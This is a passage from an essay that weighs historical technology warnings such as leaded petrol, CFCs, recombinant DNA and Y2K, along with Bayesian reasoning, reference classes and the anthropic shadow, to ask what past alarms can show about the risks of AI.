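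Even if every case were labeled correctly, the list could not show how often warnings are false, because it includes only warnings that someone had called false alarms. It leaves out warnings that nobody disputes and false alarms that nobody complained about. Hansen and colleagues do show that critics of regulation had proved few of their accusations. That is not enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that worries about false positives are no reasonable argument against precaution.

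A fairer list would be compiled before anyone knew how the warnings would turn out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this by using 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had compiled by 1977. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that a generation later Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or about 42%, false. With only 31 cases, chance alone could move that figure by about 17 percentage points either way.

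Mazur also looked for signs that might have distinguished the valid warnings at the time. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners, and more often appeared when the news was not full of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) fits neither pattern. She was writing as a journalist, and her readers had recently heard about thalidomide and contaminated cranberries.

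Mazur counts the 1959 cranberry scare as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner classify it as undecided. Disagreements like this and different ways of choosing cases help explain why one study found 5% false alarms and the other 42%.

### A collection of missed warnings

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies on hazards such as asbestos and mad cow disease. All of the cases were missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner wrote their study of 88 cases as a chapter for the second volume to fill this gap.

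The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* finds that the delay between a credible warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. It also finds that officials often treated a lack of evidence as reassurance when nobody had looked for any. British officials kept saying there was no evidence that cows passed mad cow disease to their calves, but research on the question began only in 1989, three years after the disease was identified, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

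These volumes have the opposite bias from Pessimists Archive. They cover warnings that people should have heeded and leave out those that deserved to be ignored. They are good evidence about how institutions fail, but a reader who counted their cases would conclude that nearly every warning is right.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Individual cases show why true and false warnings are hard to count. Two of the clearest true warnings were about inventions by Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors.

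In the early 1920s Midgley found that tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, write that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would linger over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked Midgley about this, he replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted nobody had collected experimental data. In 1924 five workers at one plant went mad and died within a few days. The manufacturers sold the additive as "Ethyl", without the word "lead".

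At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. A committee of experts asked for further research under the Surgeon General, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference*. But for decades hardly anyone outside the industry's influence studied the question. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how companies funded scientists willing to support them. About 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

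Henderson was right about both the danger of lead and the politics. Lead damages children's brains at levels that cause no obvious symptoms, and the damage is mostly permanent. The United States and Europe began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and 1980s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. Experts in 1925 considered alcohol a cleaner and equally effective additive, so giving up lead would not have meant giving up cars.

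Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family of gases that includes Freon. They seemed an excellent replacement for the poisonous or flammable gases in early refrigerators, and for decades nobody even imagined that they could harm the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Then in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens when CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

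Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning had been too mild, because they did not know that ice clouds over Antarctica would speed up the destruction of ozone.

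Thirteen years passed between the CFC warning and the treaty, compared with about fifty between Henderson's warning and the start of the lead phase-out. By 1974 governments had environmental agencies and independent scientists to advise them, which probably helped. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes.

### A burning atmosphere and a pause in genetics

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release energy, heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Such a fire can spread only if

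energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

When physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Edward Teller and two colleagues later wrote up a fuller calculation. They deliberately chose assumptions that favoured ignition, and still found that energy losses always exceeded the gains. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded, but the physicists had been satisfied before the test.

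In this case physicists could settle a fear about the end of the world with calculations based on known science, and more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since then have confirmed their answer. But nuclear physicists could also be badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

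By 1974, geneticists had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. That July, Paul Berg, who had postponed such an experiment, and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest work. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the suspected danger, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

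The US government issued strict rules on genetic engineering research in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. Researchers meanwhile tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. The specific fear now looks largely unfounded, but genetic engineering can cause serious harm. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a virus of mice, had unintentionally made it kill even some vaccinated animals. The 1974 pause delayed research by a few years at most, and people could undo it once they knew more, unlike the lead that had already settled in the soil.

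### Rutherford and Szilard

Confident dismissals can also be wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his later account, he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he realized how atoms might be made to release power.

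Rutherford was thinking of experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, so the experiments used much more energy than they released. Szilard wanted to find an element that gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. Those two would split two more atoms, whose neutrons would split four, then eight. After about 80 doublings, a chain reaction started by a single neutron would have split roughly a kilogram of uranium.

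In 1933 Szilard did not know that uranium could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea of a chain reaction anyway, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and Szilard helped build the first working reactor, in Chicago, four years later.

Rutherford had judged the methods of his day correctly but wrongly treated them as the only ones, as Simon Newcomb had done with flying machines. Szilard's warning is hard to classify as a false alarm or a sound one. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the warning helped persuade the United States to build one.

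### Warnings that came true and stopped mattering

The blogger algon33 argues in "The Doomers Were Right" (2025) that many mocked predictions were accurate. In this account, coffee houses bred revolution, machines put textile workers such as the croppers of Yorkshire out of work, and books made people value memory less, but later generations had different values and did not mind these changes. Quillette makes a similar point about moralists who feared that cars would encourage casual sex.

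Whether the warning about coffee houses was a false alarm depends partly on one's view of monarchy. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because people met there to criticize his government. In July 1789, Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before they stormed the Bastille.

As evidence about warnings in general, the essay has the same weakness as Pessimists Archive, since algon33 chose examples that suited the argument. The essay also gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It concedes that the critics exaggerated and that the benefits outweighed the harms overall. But it is right that many warnings contain both a prediction and a judgement. Someone who warns that a machine will end a way of life, and that this would be terrible, may predict the change correctly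 but be unable to persuade anyone born later that it was terrible. This applies much less to warnings about lead poisoning, which people still consider harmful even though their values have changed.

### Why a heeded warning can look false

A warning that people acted on in time can end up on a list of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include the destruction of the ozone layer. Critics called it exaggerated in a 1994 book, seven years after the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which nobody had restricted CFCs, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

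The millennium bug is harder to classify as a false alarm. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the fear had been a hoax, because countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few problems. That is reasonable evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries also used software that its makers had already repaired elsewhere.

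Programmers could test for the Y2K bug in advance by setting a computer's clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watching what it did. Some systems failed, so the danger was real, but the test could not show how much damage they would have done together if nobody had fixed them.

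## Whether past fears are evidence about present dangers

People draw opposite lessons from the history of fears about technology. Some argue that earlier generations were wrong to fear coffee and looms, so the fear of AI is probably wrong too. Looms are weak support for this argument, because textile machines ruined many of the people who feared them. Others argue that the danger must be real because storytellers have warned about artificial beings since Homer.

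### "People used to fear coffee"

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the bluntest version of the reassuring argument, that the fear of AI is only the newest of many scares and every earlier one was mistaken. One of its examples is a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, which was followed instead by an age of obesity. But plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug took the danger seriously, and their high-yielding wheat helped to prevent famine, so this was at least partly a warning that people heeded.

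Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* compares teachers' fears that chatbots will stop students from thinking with a complaint made in Venice in the early days of printing. A lover of manuscripts named de Strata told the Doge that the printing press was a moral danger, but the Doge ignored him. A reader replied in the comments that "not every panic is unfounded simply because it resembles an older one".

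In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger of AI seriously, read an online thread about coffee and tried to find a valid form of the argument. Taken literally, it says that because one fear was mistaken, a different fear is mistaken too. He thought this no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander considered several things people might mean when they cite past fears that proved wrong. They might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they make the same argument about overpopulation, which is not a technology. They might be asking for humility, since worried people have been wrong before, but that only refutes someone who claims to be certain, and few people do. Alexander admitted that his own side argues in much the same way when it cites Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine," as a reason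 not to rule out superintelligence.

Coffee might also be a reminder of the many panics that came to nothing, but people took other dangers, such as tobacco, too lightly. The reminder is useful only if we know which group is larger, and nobody has a reliable count. The study of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four as false alarms, but its cases were not a fair sample of warnings.

Finally, coffee might be one small piece of evidence among many. If one side in a war has good tanks, that is some evidence that it will win. It is much weaker evidence if the speaker went looking for facts that favour that side, because almost any army is good at something. People who cite coffee have usually gone looking for examples that support their view.

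Some of Alexander's readers suggested better versions of the argument. One proposed, as a rule of thumb, that threats usually don't materialize when the person describing them stands to gain from being believed. That is a sensible way to judge salesmen's claims, but some of the people who warn about AI don't stand to gain from being believed.

Another reader described a person who hears two experts reach opposite conclusions, when either expert could easily out-argue him. He cannot judge their arguments, but he knows that many people have predicted the end of the world and that it has not ended. This is the best defence of the coffee argument, because most people cannot spend months studying AI. But the same person also knows that experts have given false reassurances, for example about lead in petrol, so the historical record should make him doubt both.

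A third reply concerned complaints about the young. If old people in every generation say the young are getting worse, whatever the young are actually like, the complaint provides no evidence about them. The same reasoning applies to alarms about technology, to an extent that simple arithmetic can show.

### How much a false alarm proves

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that a nervous public raises the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the harmless ones. Out of 200 technologies, people would raise the alarm about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 152 of the 190 harmless ones.

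| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People raise the alarm | 9 | 152 | 161 |
| Nobody raises the alarm | 1 | 38 | 39 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Before we know whether anyone has raised an alarm, the chance that a technology is dangerous is 5%. It rises to 9 in 161, or 5.6%, if someone raises an alarm, and falls to 1 in 39, or 2.6%, if no one does.

A historian who looked up all 161 alarms would find that 94% of them were false. Even so, the technologies people feared were about twice as likely to be dangerous as the ones nobody feared. Because false alarms are so frequent, a new alarm is only weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety.

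Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general form:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if dangerous ÷ chance of an alarm if harmless)

Here the odds before the alarm are 10 to 190, and the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if the fraction were below 1, meaning that people worry more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. This is possible, since nobody worried about CFCs for decades, during which a paediatrician regarded radio dramas as an addiction. But collections of mistaken fears cannot show that people generally worry this way, because they leave out the dangers that nobody noticed.

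The record of false alarms should still change some people's minds. In this example, anyone who had assumed that public alarms are right half the time should lower their estimate from 50% to 5.6%, but not below the 5% that applied before the alarm.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) assess an economic model in which people who rely on AI stop producing shared knowledge. They recall earlier fears about writing, printing and the telephone, and conclude that a long series of failed predictions of mental decline "should lower the prior assigned to any new instance", meaning the probability assigned before looking at the evidence about that case. They also accept that the past failures do not prove the fear about AI false, because earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted thoughts, while an AI agent can do the reasoning itself.

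Kallel and El Louadi then look at Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another. Questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, relative to comparable platforms. People may be sharing less knowledge, or they may have moved the same reasoning to private chats. A study that could tell these apart would be more useful than another example of past fears about the telephone.

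Who raises the alarm also matters. Suppose 10 of 200 technologies are dangerous, and specialists warn about 60% of the dangerous ones (6) and 10% of the harmless ones (19). A warning from them would raise the chance that a technology is dangerous from 5% to 24%. Allan Mazur found that valid warnings came more often from ordinary scientific research, which suggests that some sources are in fact more reliable than others. It is debatable whether AI researchers are as reliable as these specialists, since they know the systems best but have often been wrong about dates.

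Even 5.6% can be a good reason to act. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

### Which past cases to count

The starting figure of 5 in 100 was made up. Replacing it with a real one requires choosing a reference class, the group of past cases to compare AI with. The base rate is the share of those cases that turned out badly.

Statisticians have no general method for choosing which group to judge a case by when it belongs to several. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. A consumptive Englishman belongs to both groups, so the two rates support opposite predictions about whether Madeira would help him. The same problem arises when past fears are used to judge the dangers of AI, which belongs to more than two groups.

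| Reference class | Examples | What happened | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer novelties | Coffee, novels, bicycles | Serious harm was rare | A bicycle cannot act without its rider |
| Labour-saving machines | Shearing frames, tractors | Some workers never recovered, but mass unemployment did not last | Each machine could do only a few kinds of work |
| Weapons | Guns, nuclear bombs | They killed many people, as their makers intended, but not everyone | Most AI systems are not designed to kill |
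| One species displacing another | *Homo sapiens* and other human species | All the other human species disappeared | People design AI and can test it |

Someone who compares AI to coffee, which people once feared, will think a catastrophe very unlikely, while someone who compares it to the humans who displaced the Neanderthals will think one close to certain. Each can answer the other's base rate with a different one without examining an AI system. People who argue about AI online call this "reference class tennis".

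The case of the Neanderthals is less conclusive than it seems. Researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals died out, and many living people carry some of their DNA because they interbred with our ancestors. The other reference classes have problems too. "Technology" includes both paper clips and nerve gas, so we can learn little about any one invention from an average over all of it.

People who give up on base rates may have nothing to put in their place. In *contra hanson on ai risk*, the economist Robin Hanson answers a critic who objects to estimating the pace of change from historical trends: "you offer no other basis for estimating such rates". He adds that the disaster his critic describes needs several further assumptions. Hanson is right that calling a reference class arbitrary does not produce a better estimate. But a trend drawn from farming and industry is only as reliable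 as the reasons for thinking that AI will follow it.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, where a company can find data on thousands of 50-year-old smokers. For AI, the narrow class would be machines more capable than people at nearly everything, but none exist yet, and the many members of the wider classes barely resemble such machines.

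*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons when discussing risk and with the Industrial Revolution when discussing the economy, and treats these perspectives as "not mutually exclusive". Using different comparisons makes sense because "replacement" has different meanings. The history of looms may help predict what happens to clerks but reveal little about whether anyone can shut down an AI agent.

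People who are unsure which class applies can also weigh several. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that AI belongs with technologies that have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 20% likely that it belongs with things that have a 40% chance. The overall chance is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%

Most of the total risk comes from the class this person considers unlikely. Two people can therefore agree that AI is probably an ordinary technology and still disagree widely about the risk, because one gives the frightening class a weight of 20% and the other 1%. Pointing out that technology is usually good also doesn't answer a warning about catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to be the best invention in history and still think a one-in-ten chance of disaster is far too high.

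### What survivors cannot record

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that we should not be reassured by the fact that people have always predicted the end of the world and it has never ended, because nobody could have observed anything else. If the world had ended, no one would be left to record the correct prediction. For all we know, the paper concludes, people who predict doomsday may be very good at it.

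The essay borrows this idea from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. An "anthropic shadow" is the part of history that observers cannot see because it would have prevented them from existing. For example, we could never find evidence that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit the earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to look for the crater.

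They illustrate the effect with a volcanic eruption so large that people have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given period. On 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. They would also be alive on the 500 planets without one. So among the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. With *P* as the chance of an eruption and *Q* as the chance of surviving it, the calculation is

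chance of a past eruption, given survivors = *PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 9%

The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the estimate based on history. The gap is greater for events that are harder to survive. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that people can estimate the danger from the record of past disasters in the ordinary way. Survivors do tend to see fewer disasters than the average planet suffers, but their survival is also evidence that their planet is one of the safer ones. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out.

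Thomas compares two hypothetical studies of a Mediterranean diet. In the first, a researcher seeks out ten people who eat this way and are already 100 years old. The fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for the diet. In the second, the researcher chooses ten people at random when they are young, and all of them reach 100, which would be strong evidence for it. Believers in the anthropic shadow treat humanity's survival like the first study, but Thomas thinks this assumption is unjustified.

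The effects cancel in an example with 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. People again survive one eruption in ten. A survivor who finds no trace of an eruption could be on any of 500 dangerous planets or 900 safer ones, so the chance of being on a dangerous planet is 36%. A survivor who finds traces could be on any of 50 dangerous planets or 10 safer ones, so the chance is 83%. If eruptions never killed anyone, the numbers would be 500 and 900 without traces, and 500 and 100 with them. The chances would still be 36% and 83%, so deadly eruptions reduce the number of survivors but do not change what each survivor should believe.

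Rose (2024) found Thomas's paper persuasive and started a long discussion with a forum post of the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One participant, Trammell, worked through a similar case and also got 36% under either of the two leading rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Another, Lukas Finnveden, found that under one of those rules the answer rises to 38.5% if there is a second inhabited planet. He doubted that the effect was ever large, and Trammell thought it came from a different puzzle.

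Thomas's argument is stronger, and his conclusion is reassuring about old dangers. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of humans surviving that long would have been about two in a billion.

Humanity's survival so far is much less reassuring about new dangers than about old ones. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and even if the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, they would have had a 44% chance of getting through those years without one. They have not yet lived with superintelligence. Failed prophecies are poor evidence about AI, whether or not our survival biases our estimates of catastrophic risk (the "anthropic shadow"), because most of them were made before AI existed.

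### When a story counts as evidence

Bayes's theorem also undermines the claim that the myths warned us. A story is evidence of a danger only if people would be more likely to tell it when the danger is real. Čapek knew nothing about the AI systems of 2026, and he would have written *R.U.R.* the same way whether or not they were going to prove controllable. The probability of the story is the same in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the story doesn't change the odds.

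Even a thousand similar stories about machine uprisings are weak evidence of real danger, because writers borrow from one another and an uprising makes a better plot than a machine that works. Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that even people who do not believe *The Terminator* often start from it and ask how far reality will differ.

A starting point can influence people's estimates even when they know it is worthless. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of subjects, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw it stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A critic who says that AI will be less murderous than the Terminator may be adjusting from a film in the same way, and so may an enthusiast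 who imagines a loyal robot servant.

Novelists sometimes know something about the dangers they describe. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping atomic bombs, and Leo Szilard read the book the year before he thought of the chain reaction. Wells took the idea from the work of Frederick Soddy, a chemist who studied radioactivity. A reader in 1914 could have learned from the novel that atoms hold enormous energy, but the evidence was in Soddy's experiments.

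Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a claim because it sounds like a story. In *Why They Disagree*, some speakers attribute the fear of AI to fiction and culture rather than a rational assessment of the risk. Another attributes talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Ryan Briggs writes that warnings about AI closely match prophecies of a messiah, and calls this "at minimum an exceptional coincidence".

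Briggs may be right about the resemblance, but it has more than one possible explanation. He mentions Jason Wagner's suggestion that the danger could be real but so strange that people describe it with the religious stories they already know. Since both invented dangers and real but unfamiliar ones could produce the resemblance, it does little to show which kind this is.

Eighteenth-century scholars made a mistake of this kind about meteorites. Country people had long reported stones falling from the sky, and many educated men dismissed these reports as superstition. In 1772 a committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier examined one such stone and concluded that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. Then in April 1803 about 3,000 stones fell around the French town of L'Aigle. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there, collected samples and questioned witnesses, and his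 report convinced most of the doubters.

A cultural explanation of a fear can still be useful. If people would fear AI whatever it was like, we can learn nothing about AI from their fear, just as we learn nothing about the young from complaints about them. But the explanation does not weaken evidence from other sources. METR's investigators studied what OpenAI's agents had done, and films could not have created the record of those actions.

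Pessimists can also offer a psychological explanation, attributing other people's calm to complacency. Since each side can explain why the other would believe what it does even if it were false, these explanations don't settle which side is right.

An exaggerated fear can also have a real problem behind it. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the panic over teenagers sending sexual messages by phone, which drew attention away from more serious concerns about privacy, consent and the prosecution of young people. Someone who dismissed the whole subject as a panic would also have missed those concerns.

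### Testing an analogy

Most people who bring up Icarus are arguing by analogy rather than claiming that the myth proves anything. Philosophers have worked out how to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse recommended comparing two cases by sorting their features into likenesses, differences and things not yet known. She then asked whether the likenesses are causally connected to the conclusion. If one car's brakes have failed, that is a reason to worry about another car only if its brakes are similar, even if the two cars share a colour, a price and an owner. Paul Bartha developed this approach in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires anyone arguing by analogy to state exactly how the features produce the result in the familiar case, and then to check that nothing in the new case would prevent the same result.

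Benjamin Franklin made a good argument from analogy in 1749. He listed a dozen properties that lightning shares with electric sparks, such as their colour, their crooked path and the way metals conduct them. He knew that sharp points attract electricity, and inferred that they might attract lightning too. The inference was reasonable because the shared properties suggested a shared cause, but he did not treat it as proof. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made." French investigators did the experiment in 1752 and found that he was right.

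The comparison between Icarus and AI does less well.

| Feature | Icarus | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power | Wings let people fly | AI does work that once needed human intelligence | Alike |
| Warning | The maker warns the user | Some makers warn the public | Alike |
| Response | The user ignores the warning | Companies continue, with some precautions | Partly alike |
| Known limit | The maker knows that heat melts wax | Nobody knows at what point control would fail | Different |
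| Cause of harm | The device stops working | The device works too well, or towards the wrong goal | Different |
| Aims of the device | None | Agents pursue goals | Different |
| Victims | The user | Possibly people who never used it | Different |
| Chance to learn | The maker survives | Unknown for the worst cases | Unknown |

The similarities between Icarus and AI are all about how people behave. They get a new power, someone warns them, and they carry on. The same was true of the first railway passengers, who were mostly unharmed. Icarus dies from physical causes, because the air grows hotter as he climbs and melts the wax in his wings. None of the similarities connects a more capable AI system with a loss of control, so anyone who believes in that connection has to establish it by studying AI.

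Even the myth's claim that flying higher melts the wax is false. In the lower atmosphere, the air cools by about 6.5°C with every kilometre of height, so climbing would have kept the wax firmer. Ovid's readers have only his word for what happens to the wings, unlike Franklin, who could rely on what sparks do because he had watched them.

Max Tegmark's use of the Icarus myth holds up fairly well once the table is filled in, because he gives separate reasons for thinking that AGI would be uncontrollable and uses the myth only to make them memorable. People who offer the myth instead of reasons are left without an argument.

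The same test applies to reassuring analogies. Yampolskiy discusses the popular remark that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The analogy depends on Mars being far away and nobody trying to fill it, but companies are already spending enormous sums to build more capable AI. He quotes the reply that AI development is more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

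He also cites the argument that nobody wrote rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly. But AI systems are already in use, so the comparison with the time before flight no longer holds, and the worst AI failures, unlike early plane crashes, might leave nobody to learn from them. Yampolskiy goes further and considers history an unreliable basis for any sceptical prediction about AI, but if so, it must be equally unreliable for alarming predictions.

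The horse is a better analogy for pessimists. In a working paper presented at the Hoover Institution, Matthew Lowenstein compares people under superintelligence with horses under human beings, though he admits that the comparison has limits. He argues that neither trade nor competition between different AI systems would protect people. It is well documented that tractors replaced horses on farms. Comparative advantage did not save the horses, because it guarantees that a worker has something to trade but not that the trade will pay for the worker's food.

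The analogy is weakest at Bartha's second step, which is to check whether anything would block the same result for people. People have advantages that horses lacked, such as votes and property, and these might block it. The analogy therefore depends on whether people would keep those advantages, which we cannot learn from the history of the horse.

### Hans Jonas and the worse prophecy

If people cannot tell from past alarms or old stories how dangerous AI is, they have to decide what to do without knowing. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when humanity itself is at stake and experts cannot agree on a technology's distant effects, people should pay more attention to the prophecy of disaster than to the prophecy of happiness.

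Jonas had three reasons. Evolution moves in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, but modern technology takes huge steps that may leave no time to correct them. Technologies also gather momentum, so people who freely take the first step may find that they have no choice about the later ones, much as the machine-breakers in *Erewhon* feared. Most importantly, he believed that although a man may bet his own house, nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of the whole human race, because future generations have not agreed to the bet.

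He also defended people whose warnings do not come true. They speak to prevent the disaster, so he considered it deeply unjust to mock them because things turned out well. This is a fair defence of a warning that people heeded, but someone who raised a false alarm can use it just as easily.

Rules of this sort face a powerful objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precaution, because every option carries risks. One person can prophesy that AI will destroy humanity, and another that a pandemic will do it because people held back the AI that could have stopped it. Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between these prophecies without some idea of how likely each one is. It also needs a minimum probability, or anyone could stop any project by inventing a terrible enough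 story about it.

Delaying advanced AI harms people even if nobody is threatened with extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. If advanced AI prevented all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, postponing it for a year would result in about 60 million deaths, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.07 points would be enough.

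Jonas would have rejected this calculation, because he cared above all about people who do not exist yet, and counting them makes extinction far worse. He allowed gambling with everything only to escape a supreme evil, not to improve on what people already have. Those who want to build AI quickly could argue that disease and ageing are such an evil. Jonas would probably have called defeating them an improvement, since humanity has always lived with both and neither threatens to end it, though a patient with a year to live might disagree.

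The calculation also assumes that a delay makes AI safer. It might, if researchers used the year to learn how to control the systems they have, but it might instead give less careful developers time to catch up. If everybody did the same work a year later, the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the danger.
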